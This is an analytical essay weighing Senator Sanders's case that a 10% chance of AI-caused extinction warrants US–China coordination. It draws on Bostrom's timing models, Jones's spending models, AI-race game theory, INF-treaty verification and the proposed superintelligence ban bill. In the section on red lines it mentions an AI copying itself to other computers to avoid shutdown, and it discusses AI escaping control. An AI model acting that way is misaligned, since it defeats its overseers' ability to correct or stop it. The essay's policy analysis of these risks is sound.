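Some critics distrust any argument that multiplies a probability by an enormous harm. Their standard example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. An unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a trillion. If he goes strictly by expected value, the stranger can persuade him by promising two trillion times the contents of the wallet. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the stranger can promise more.

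On this view, Sanders is like the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who demands money by threatening a huge but very unlikely harm. The objection is that the end of humanity would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any ordinary concern, and governments that reasoned this way could end up obeying whoever described the worst disaster.

The objection is a good one for tiny probabilities, but 10% is not tiny. It is slightly less than the chance of three coin tosses all landing heads. People buy insurance and wear seat belts because of much smaller risks, and HSE's limit for the public is a thousandth of 10%, though it applies to a single year. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, about 1 in 260, is well within the range that regulators and insurers routinely deal with.

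The size of the harm is also fixed. The stranger can keep raising the reward, but Sanders's argument needs to count only the 8.3 billion people now alive. Some arguments about extinction also count the trillions of people who might live in the future, and these are more vulnerable to the objection because the speaker can make the total as large as they like. Shulman and Thornley make the related objection that democratic governments cannot base policy on such arguments, because doing so would mean reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

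The objection does apply to a "better safe than sorry" argument that gives no probability. A senator who said that any possibility of extinction justifies any precaution would be in Pascal's position. A critic might also reply that the 10% figure is as unsupported as the stranger's promise. But that critic is disputing the estimate, and is no longer arguing that a real 10% chance would be too small to matter.

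### The cost of delay

Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped draw attention to the danger, has since made the most detailed case against treating a 10% chance as decisive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) addresses an argument almost identical to Sanders's, that it would be wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to "even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation." Bostrom replies that about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, aging and other causes that superintelligence might be able to prevent. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once from an operation but will die anyway without it.

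He begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at the start, building it increases life expectancy when

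(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. At a 10% risk, a gain of about four and a half years would be enough to break even.

These figures show that a 10% risk can be worth taking when the alternative is never taking it. They are much weaker evidence that it is worth taking now if waiting would reduce it. Few patients would agree to an operation with a 10% death rate this week if a safer surgeon were available next month. Bostrom accepts this, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

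In his models, waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but more people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch as soon as possible. Higher risks justify longer waits, though usually of less than ten years. An early launch is also favored when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when progress is moderate. But if the initial risk is extremely high and researchers make almost no progress, the best policy is never to launch. People who care less about the distant future, or who would not risk their remaining years for a chance at many more, should generally wait longer.

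The trade can be measured roughly in lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, for example from 10% to 9.25%. Safety researchers might well manage that in a year. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, however, even removing the risk completely would justify a delay of only about six months. Their lower figure weakens Sanders's argument most here, because it leaves a reasonable case for precautions but almost none for a long pause, at least on these assumptions.

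The assumptions strongly favor speed, since cures would take time to reach everyone and might not work on everything. Bostrom's models favor speed even more in one respect, because they give each person a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before launch, while only about 1 in 130 people now dies each year. Fewer than a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as the models imply, which suggests the best waiting times are somewhat longer than he calculates.

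Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today. Extinction would prevent future generations from being born, and he notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays can be right if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Introducing an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that it leaves out important factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. Governments do not usually give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but most voters care about their grandchildren, including those not yet born.

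Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's analysis implies that older people should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than the young do, because they have less time to wait for it. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he evidently thinks the risk is high enough to outweigh this reason for haste.

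A precautionary rule is harder to apply when both choices involve irreversible harm. Deaths from cancer during a pause are as irreversible as deaths caused by AI. But a government can end a mistaken pause, and the survivors can still build superintelligence later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This difference gives Sanders a good reason to prefer delay when the evidence is unclear, though it does not help people who are already ill.

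Even Bostrom recommends a pause in many of the cases he considers. He would move quickly until the technology is ready, then wait some months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, when researchers can test the actual system. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His plan requires someone who can stop every leading company at the right moment. This supports the coordination Sanders asked for in May, but the plan conflicts with the ban on superintelligence he was seeking by December.

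Jones similarly found, in an earlier model of AI and economic growth, that people should be willing to accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI also reduces mortality. Houlden (2024) extended that model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and found that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI, because people could then get the benefits more slowly without taking those risks.

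### Whether action would reduce the risk

A large risk justifies a policy only if the policy would reduce that risk. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and nobody could deflect it, there would be no point in spending money on rockets. An agreement that lowered the chance of extinction from AI from 10% to 9% would save an expected 83 million lives, but one that drove development to less careful companies could increase the risk.

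In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. If spending could remove the whole risk, it would be worth spending more than a tenth of GDP a year for ten years.

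Since no amount of money is likely to eliminate the risk, Jones adjusts the calculation. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He also assumes that people feel each further sacrifice more as they become poorer. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP, about $13,400 a person, every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

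Jones did not publish a result for exactly 10%, but putting that figure into his equation and leaving everything else unchanged gives spending of about 40% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to a little over 5%. No government is going to spend that much, and the model was not built to give precise advice about sacrifices on that scale. But the model strongly supports Sanders's third premise, because it would justify very large spending even if the risk were 1% and only the interests of people alive today counted.

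The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 leads to the opposite conclusion. Spread evenly, it is about 0.05% per decade, and at that level Jones's model gives no reason to spend anything. But that result depends on his assumption that safety is expensive. Talks between governments cost almost nothing compared with a year's GDP, so they could be worthwhile even at a risk too small to justify a huge research program.

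Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of money would remove. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0 and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, though it was still best to spend nothing in about 13% of the simulations.

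The higher the risk, the less effective precautions need to be to justify spending money on them. By Jones's approximate formula, precautions against a 1% risk stop being worth any money if they are only about a third as effective as he assumes. Against a 10% risk, their effectiveness would have to fall to about a thirtieth of what he assumes. Sanders's argument can therefore hold even if it is quite uncertain whether his remedy would work. But it still needs some reason to think the remedy would work, and Jones's model doesn't provide one, because it deals with spending by a society that acts as one. Sanders wants rival governments to restrain their companies, and how much that would reduce the risk depends on whether they would all do it.

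## Whether a shared danger requires agreement between rival states

Sanders's fourth premise is that no country can remove the risk alone, because an AI system that escapes control in one country can do harm in any other. If the United States stopped all work on advanced AI, the risk would probably fall, because fewer companies would be trying to build superintelligence. But Chinese companies could continue, so the risk would not disappear.

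That reasoning covers only dangers that cross borders. Any government can protect its own teenagers from harmful chatbots, and Max Tegmark told the April panel that allowing such products because of China "makes absolutely no sense". He also wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell anything, as carmakers and sandwich shops must. A country could require this without consulting any other, and the requirement would make a disaster at its own companies less likely.

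How much a country can reduce the risk alone depends on how far ahead its companies are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). But *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) quotes Stanford researchers who concluded a month earlier that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". If Bessent is right, the United States could slow down for a while and remove much of the near-term risk with little sacrifice, but if the Stanford researchers are right, Chinese companies would soon be building whatever American companies had given up.

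### How competition raises the risk

A race can also make each competitor more dangerous than it would be alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explores this with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level, which is the share of possible precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that took half of the possible precautions has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

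The other important quantity is "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a reason to cut safety slightly to get ahead, and its rivals have the same reason. They stop only when another cut would add more risk than it is worth. If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, the safety level they settle on is

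*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is how much differences in ability matter. If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 1, two teams with the highest enmity settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls by half, it is zero.

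Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing, so these numbers are not forecasts. But the model explains how competent people who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Enmity is how bad each rival thinks losing would be compared with a disaster, so it falls when rivals become friendlier or come to think a disaster would be worse.

One result complicates arms control agreements, which depend on each side knowing something about what the other is doing. If the two hostile teams know each other's ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a country is obeying the rules without revealing how close it is to superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can hinder trust, and they suggest that rivals share discoveries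 or merge their projects.

### An example with two states

An invented example shows when the fear of disaster is enough to stop a race. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10 points of national advantage, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 6% if one does and 10% if both do. Each state loses *D* points in a catastrophe. The table gives one state's average result in each case.

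| The state | Its rival | Result | *D* = 50 | *D* = 200 | *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 − 0.06*D* | 7 | −2 | −8 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 − 0.06*D* | −13 | −22 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −0.10*D* | −5 | −20 | −30 |

At *D* = 50, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does (7 is better than 0, and −5 is better than −13). Both therefore race and get −5, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each state gains by breaking it. An agreement would have to penalize racing by more than 8 points to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

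At *D* = 200, a state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. An agreement can work without a penalty if each government believes the other will keep to it. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

At *D* = 300, each state does better by holding back whether or not its rival races, so neither needs an agreement.

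An agreement matters most when *D* is between 167 and 250, where governments are quite frightened of a catastrophe but not terrified. Below that range an agreement is hard to enforce, and above it governments would hold back without one.

The risk depends on both governments' views of the danger. If one puts *D* at 50 and the other at 300, the first races, the second holds back, and a 6% risk remains. If the second puts *D* at 200 instead, it races too, because it knows its rival will, and the risk rises to 10%. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a strong interest in persuading its rival to do the same.

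The governments also have to believe the probabilities. If both think the chances are a tenth as large, 0.6% and 1%, the turning points rise to about 1,670 and 2,500, and even a state that sets *D* at 300 would race. Sanders's 10% figure therefore matters to both the third and fourth premises. Few governments would deny that extinction is worse than losing a technological contest, so those that race anyway presumably think extinction is very unlikely, or less likely if they win.

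### What more detailed models find

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues found the same three patterns in a more detailed model of two states. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that benefit. In between, the outcome depends on trust.

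If the loser still gets 30% of the benefits, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. States that agreed to share AI's benefits would therefore find it easier to stop racing, even if neither became more afraid of a catastrophe.

In the model's fourth pattern, one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, but the other state sees a chance to catch up and races. If Bessent is right about China's position, American officials should worry about this case most, because a pause could be good for the United States and still give Beijing a reason to continue.

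*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that governments' fear of losing control is growing, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people think. The evidence for this is weaker than the mathematics. It consists mostly of open letters, American polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Almost none of it concerns Chinese leaders, although the model depends on what both sides believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded and which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

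Both the model and the invented example treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, since a party facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. This could happen in the invented example if the chance of catastrophe were instead 10% whether one state raced or both did. A state whose rival was racing would then face the same danger whatever it did, so *D* would no longer affect its decision, and it would race to avoid losing 10 points.

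The two conclusions differ on how much danger a second racer adds. If one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster, a country gains little safety by holding back alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a second racer adds a lot of danger because it makes the first one cut precautions. Even in the bleaker version of the example, two states that were both holding back would have no reason to start racing if *D* were above 100. An agreement could keep both from racing, but neither would hold back without one.

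### What Reagan and Gorbachev agreed

Sanders cites the Cold War as evidence that rivals can reach such an agreement. In September, Sanders (2026) wrote that Reagan and Gorbachev had "negotiated a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s" to prevent a nuclear war, and that Trump and Xi must do the same for AI.

The agreement was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two leaders signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. It also helped lead to the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, though many of those cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

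Sanders makes the treaty sound more decisive than it was. It left each country with thousands of long-range weapons, easily enough to destroy the other, and the fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to prevent a war. But the treaty eliminated an entire class of missiles, and the two governments agreed to it while they still considered each other enemies.

Neither country relied on the other's word, and Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify." Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and visited its bases at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

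Agreements without inspections have a worse record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Treaties with inspections can also fail. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

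### Why AI is harder to inspect

Governments owned the missiles they destroyed, but private companies build the most advanced AI, so an American president who signed a treaty would also need laws to make those companies obey it. Passing them would be hard in a Congress that Sanders says has never seriously discussed the danger, but governments routinely make private companies follow international rules in areas such as aviation and banking.

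Copying is a more serious problem. A missile is several meters long and takes a factory to build, but a finished AI model is a set of files that someone could copy within hours and hide almost anywhere. An inspector who watched a company delete a dangerous model could never be sure that it had deleted every copy.

Training a new model is much easier to detect because it takes large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity. An agreement that limited chips and data centers would therefore be easier to check than one that banned particular models. Still, some chips would go uncounted. Rosen reports that the chairman of a House committee on China called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat" and pointed to a single case worth $2.5 billion. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer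 chips, so governments would have to keep tightening the limits.

AI also differs from missiles because people want what it produces. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose a cure for cancer, whereas scrapping the INF missiles carried no such risk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer comparison, because uranium can fuel power stations as well as bombs. Most countries that signed it may run reactors as long as international inspectors can check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. The system has worked fairly well, although North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

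Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is and tell whether it is suitable for a bomb. No one has a comparable way to measure when an AI system becomes too capable to control. Two governments could sincerely agree to stop before that point and still disagree about where it is.

Roussel and colleagues mention the lack of ways to verify AI agreements only in a footnote, as one of several practical limits, but it deserves more weight. In the example with *D* = 200, the outcome depends on whether each government thinks the other is more likely than not to keep its promise, and inspections are the most obvious way to convince them.

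In one respect, rival states should find it easier to agree on AI than they did on nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal mainly threatens a country's enemies, while an AI system that escapes control threatens its developer too. Neither government would gain from losing control of its own AI, so both have a reason to want safeguards, even on their own companies.

### Shared interest and "safe zones"

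Tegmark relied on this shared danger when he told the panel that countries can work together "even if they don't trust each other at all". Reagan and Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other, he said, but each side knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and that the other side knew it too. He expects the same with AI once national security officials understand that the winner of a race to superintelligence would merely be the first to lose control. Neither government wants to be overthrown, he argued, so both would want nobody to build it.

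In the terms of the example, Tegmark thinks officials will eventually put *D* above 250, where each state holds back for its own sake. His argument is sound if they do. But the Cold War supports it less than he suggests. The shared fear of suicide stopped the superpowers from using nuclear weapons, but not from building tens of thousands of them. With superintelligence, by Tegmark's account, building it is the dangerous step. A government that thinks it can build one safely, or stop just before the danger begins, won't see going ahead as suicidal.

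David Krueger told the panel that the biggest obstacle to agreement was "a lack of interest and a lack of will", which he blamed mostly on ignorance of how worried the experts are. That may be partly true, but officials who know the experts' estimates may doubt them, as many researchers do.

Xue Lan's proposal relies much less on fear. He accepted that the United States and China are geopolitical rivals and argued for "safe zones" where they can cooperate anyway. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, researchers from both countries would use these zones to develop safety technology, recognize each other's standards, agree on protocols that let their systems work together, and monitor risks jointly. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

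He objected to the idea that the United States and China are in a race. In his view, companies around the world are competing to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, and a newcomer could overtake the current leaders. There is some truth in this, but Chinese companies do seem to be racing. Roussel and colleagues cite Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who in September 2025 announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

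Safe zones don't require either country to slow down, so even governments that put *D* at 50 could accept them. For the same reason, they might not stop a race. Suppose joint research halves the chance of catastrophe in the example, to 3% if one state races and 5% if both do. If *D* is 200, racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If both states were already racing, their risk falls from 10% to 5%. But if both had been holding back out of fear, they would start to race, and their risk would rise from zero to 5%. The companies are racing now, so shared safety research looks worth having, but it can't replace limits on what they build.

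### The critics' case

Before the panel took place, Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post that Responsible Statecraft quoted. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* makes a fuller version of this argument. It claims that the country that leads in AI will set the rules for it, because international standards "tend to follow power, not precede it". On this view, a country that slowed down would lose influence over how others use AI, and its rivals would not slow down in return.

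The argument for American leadership in AI is serious, since a country with no advanced AI industry would have little to offer in negotiations. But leading only gives a country the chance to set a good standard, and Tegmark complained on the panel that the United States had hardly set any. Leadership also wouldn't protect anyone if an American company lost control of its AI. The prediction that China would not reciprocate is a reason to reject a one-sided slowdown, but it is a much weaker objection to an agreement under which each side slows down only if the other does.

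Two weeks after the panel, Bessent was discussing AI with Chinese officials. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead and that Beijing wanted to talk because of the American lead. By then he and Sanders agreed on talking to China and disagreed only about whether to keep racing at the same time. Even that difference was smaller in the spring than it later became, since Sanders had said before the panel that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety.

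Bessent's explanation also fits the theory poorly. A country that is behind may well want talks to slow the leader down, but it also has the strongest temptation to break a deal and catch up. If China wants an agreement only because it is behind, Washington should insist on strict inspections.

The Washington Post's editorial board went further in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to Pekingnology, the board said the two Chinese guests had argued for giving the UN a role in setting guardrails. This is a strange summary of their panel remarks. Xue listed the UN's work among efforts he called fragmented and less effective than they should be. Zeng mentioned the UN only when recalling a briefing he had given to its Security Council.

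"Fantasy" and "dangerous" are separate charges. Cooperation is a fantasy if the two governments will never agree, or will agree and then cheat. The INF Treaty shows that bitter rivals can reach an agreement and check compliance, but AI is difficult to inspect, so this charge has some merit. Cooperation is dangerous if trying it makes Americans less safe. An agreement that only one side obeyed would do that, because the cheating country would get ahead while the other held back. Talks alone carry much less risk, and either side can walk out.

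Jack Butler called Sanders "China's useful AI idiot" in *Bernie the Dupe*, published in a Wall Street Journal newsletter. A longer extract in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* compares Sanders to Henry Wallace, a former vice president who opposed confronting the Soviet Union and hoped that friendly competition would make the two countries more alike. Butler writes that this "isn't how the Cold War ended" and that his greatest fear about AI is that a totalitarian rival will shape its future.

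Butler is right that Reagan was unlike Wallace. Reagan expanded the American military and stationed new missiles in Europe before he signed the INF Treaty. But he did sign it, with a totalitarian rival, so his example supports negotiating from a strong position, not refusing to negotiate. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, made a similar point to Axios. He called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary but wanted the US government to talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

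Rosen adds that Sanders is unwittingly helping Beijing. In June OpenAI reported that Chinese users had apparently used its models in covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI and technology policy. One group posted claims that data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Americans should know about such campaigns, but a claim isn't false just because Chinese propagandists repeat it. The posts Rosen describes were also about electricity prices and tariffs. Rosen acknowledges that OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

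An article in The Hill (2026) about Sanders's call for cooperation with China quoted the word "idiocy" from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but Warner had said it on 25 March, five weeks before the panel. According to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026), he was talking about a halt to new data centers, which Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed that day. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker," he said. Fox News reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the proposal "China First".

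Warner's objection does the most damage to something Sanders proposed, the bill, which would stop construction in the United States whatever China did. In the example, a state that holds back alone gets the worst result unless *D* is above 250. Sanders could reply that the bill also protects workers and electricity customers, and that American companies are the closest to superintelligence. But the bill doesn't fit well with his argument that the danger requires countries to act together.

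In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the assumption behind Warner's remark that "this is one where we can't lose". They examine the view that a country should prioritize reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before its rivals. A country that follows this strategy will avoid rules that slow its own companies and try to slow its rivals' companies. They argue that the strategy faces severe challenges even if only the national interest matters. It rests partly on the assumption that a rival is racing or soon will be, and each country that acts on this assumption gives the other more reason to believe it.

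Warner doesn't seem to hold the view in that strict form. According to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026), he introduced a bill in July that would require government testing of the most advanced American models. Mandatory tests can delay a release, so he evidently thinks the United States can exercise some restraint without waiting for China.

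## What cooperation Sanders asked for and what governments agreed

Coordination on AI can mean that officials from two governments meet once a year, or that the governments let each other's inspectors into their data centers. How strong a case Sanders needs depends on which kind of coordination he wants. There are four main forms.

In talks, officials or scientists exchange information and warnings, but nobody promises to restrain a company. Shared technical standards are rules about how companies must test AI systems and what those systems must never do, and each government enforces them at home. In a joint pause, governments stop their companies from building more capable systems for a limited time. A treaty ban forbids superintelligence permanently or until some condition is met.

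| Form | What governments would have to do | What they would have to check | Chance of extinction that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Send officials and share some information | Almost nothing | Far below 1% |
| Shared technical standards | Agree on tests and limits, and impose them on their own companies | Test results | Below 1% |
| Joint pause | Halt the most advanced development for a time | Chips and data centers | About 1% or more, if the extra time makes AI safer |
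| Treaty ban | Forbid superintelligence everywhere | Chips and data centers, indefinitely, in every country that could build it | Disputed, and 10% may be too low |

The last column is rough. Talks are so little burden that even a small risk justifies them. Standards are a greater burden because tests delay products. But even if the risk is only the superforecasters' 0.38%, the British safety regulator's rule calls for reasonable precautions, which could easily include shared tests.

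A one-year pause has to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, which is impossible if that chance is only 0.38% to begin with. A 10% chance can justify the pause if researchers use the year well.

The case for a permanent ban depends on which rule a government uses to judge acceptable risk. Bostrom calculates that a 10% risk is worth taking if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, but that risk exceeds the British regulator's limit. A ban that ends once researchers can show that superintelligence is safe is much easier to defend, because it is in effect a long pause. The 10% figure therefore matters most in arguing for a pause, because talks can be justified without it and a permanent ban requires further argument.

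A draft of such a treaty already exists. Scher (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that its terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, though advances in AI could weaken them later. Scher also concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### The statement of 11 May

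Sanders published his clearest list of international demands on 11 May 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. He wanted the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior. He also wanted the leaders to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective" and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

Sanders's first demand is for talks that might lead to standards. These could include red lines, which are things that no developer may allow an AI system to do, such as copying itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. Scientists can write a list of red lines in a few days, but it becomes a standard only when governments adopt it and make companies comply.

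"Safe and effective" is the standard that American law applies to new medicines, and it fits Sanders's later proposal that the government approve AI products before release. It is vague as an international demand, because Sanders didn't say who would judge the models or whether the two countries would use the same tests. Each government could meet the demand without agreeing on anything with the other.

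The third demand concerns a treaty, the most ambitious of the four forms, but it cautiously asks for progress toward one, which negotiators can make for years without signing anything. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present would also have to approve a treaty, which would be difficult for a measure that few senators had yet discussed.

The list goes straight from standards to a ban. It also gives no probability. Sanders had argued only days earlier that even a 10% chance of destruction was enough, but here he wrote only of "the existential risk posed by AI". A reader who put that risk at 1% could have accepted the first two demands, so leaving out the number did little to weaken his case for them. To justify the third, he needed either a high estimate or a rule that treats extinction as unacceptable even at low odds, and he offered neither.

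### From a letter to a bill

Sanders first asked for a pause in development in his 10 August letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The letter did not ask for international coordination. If all three had agreed, Google DeepMind and every Chinese company could still have continued development.

Sanders wrote that leading technologists at the companies had recently called on the international community to create a "pause button". But he himself asked three American companies to stop on their own, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not.

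Sanders based his case on promises the companies had made. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had made similar promises in 2025 about models that reach a "critical" level of danger, although Meta's applied only if the company could not reduce the risk. Sanders said, "That moment is here." The weakness of this argument is that each company could judge for itself whether its condition had been met. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models as low, so it could deny that it had reached that point.

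Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, later responded that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On 3 September, he and Sanders had announced a bill that would make restraint compulsory, and they introduced it on 23 September.

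The bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

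The ban may cover much more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In May, Sanders had used the word to mean a mind that is smarter than any human and operates beyond human control. Under the newer definition, a system that obeyed people and only matched their performance across many tasks would be illegal.

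That could include products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. News reports of the bill's introduction say "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed", which would set a higher threshold. The difference matters because most people who estimated the danger from superintelligence were worried about systems far more capable than humans. Their estimates are a poor argument for banning systems that only match people.

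### What the bill says about other countries

The bill's short international provisions would make it American policy to seek agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the new department would also have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

These provisions require American officials to seek cooperation, but Congress cannot require China to agree. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention inspections, although a ban's success would probably depend on them. Export controls differ from the other measures because withholding chips slows a rival down without its consent, which may make it less willing to sign any agreement.

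The American pause would begin when the bill became law, without waiting for an international agreement, and end when the department had its rules, whatever China did in the meantime. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. The bill therefore combines a pause by the United States alone with an instruction to seek a ban by all countries, but again does not include a joint pause.

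Other politicians and campaigners wanted less. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". This was the second form of cooperation, plus the inspections that the sponsors' summary leaves out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had urged Trump and Xi to make a verifiable deal, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban.

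Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Support for an unfamiliar proposal can fall once opponents describe its drawbacks, but these numbers are high for a bill this strict.

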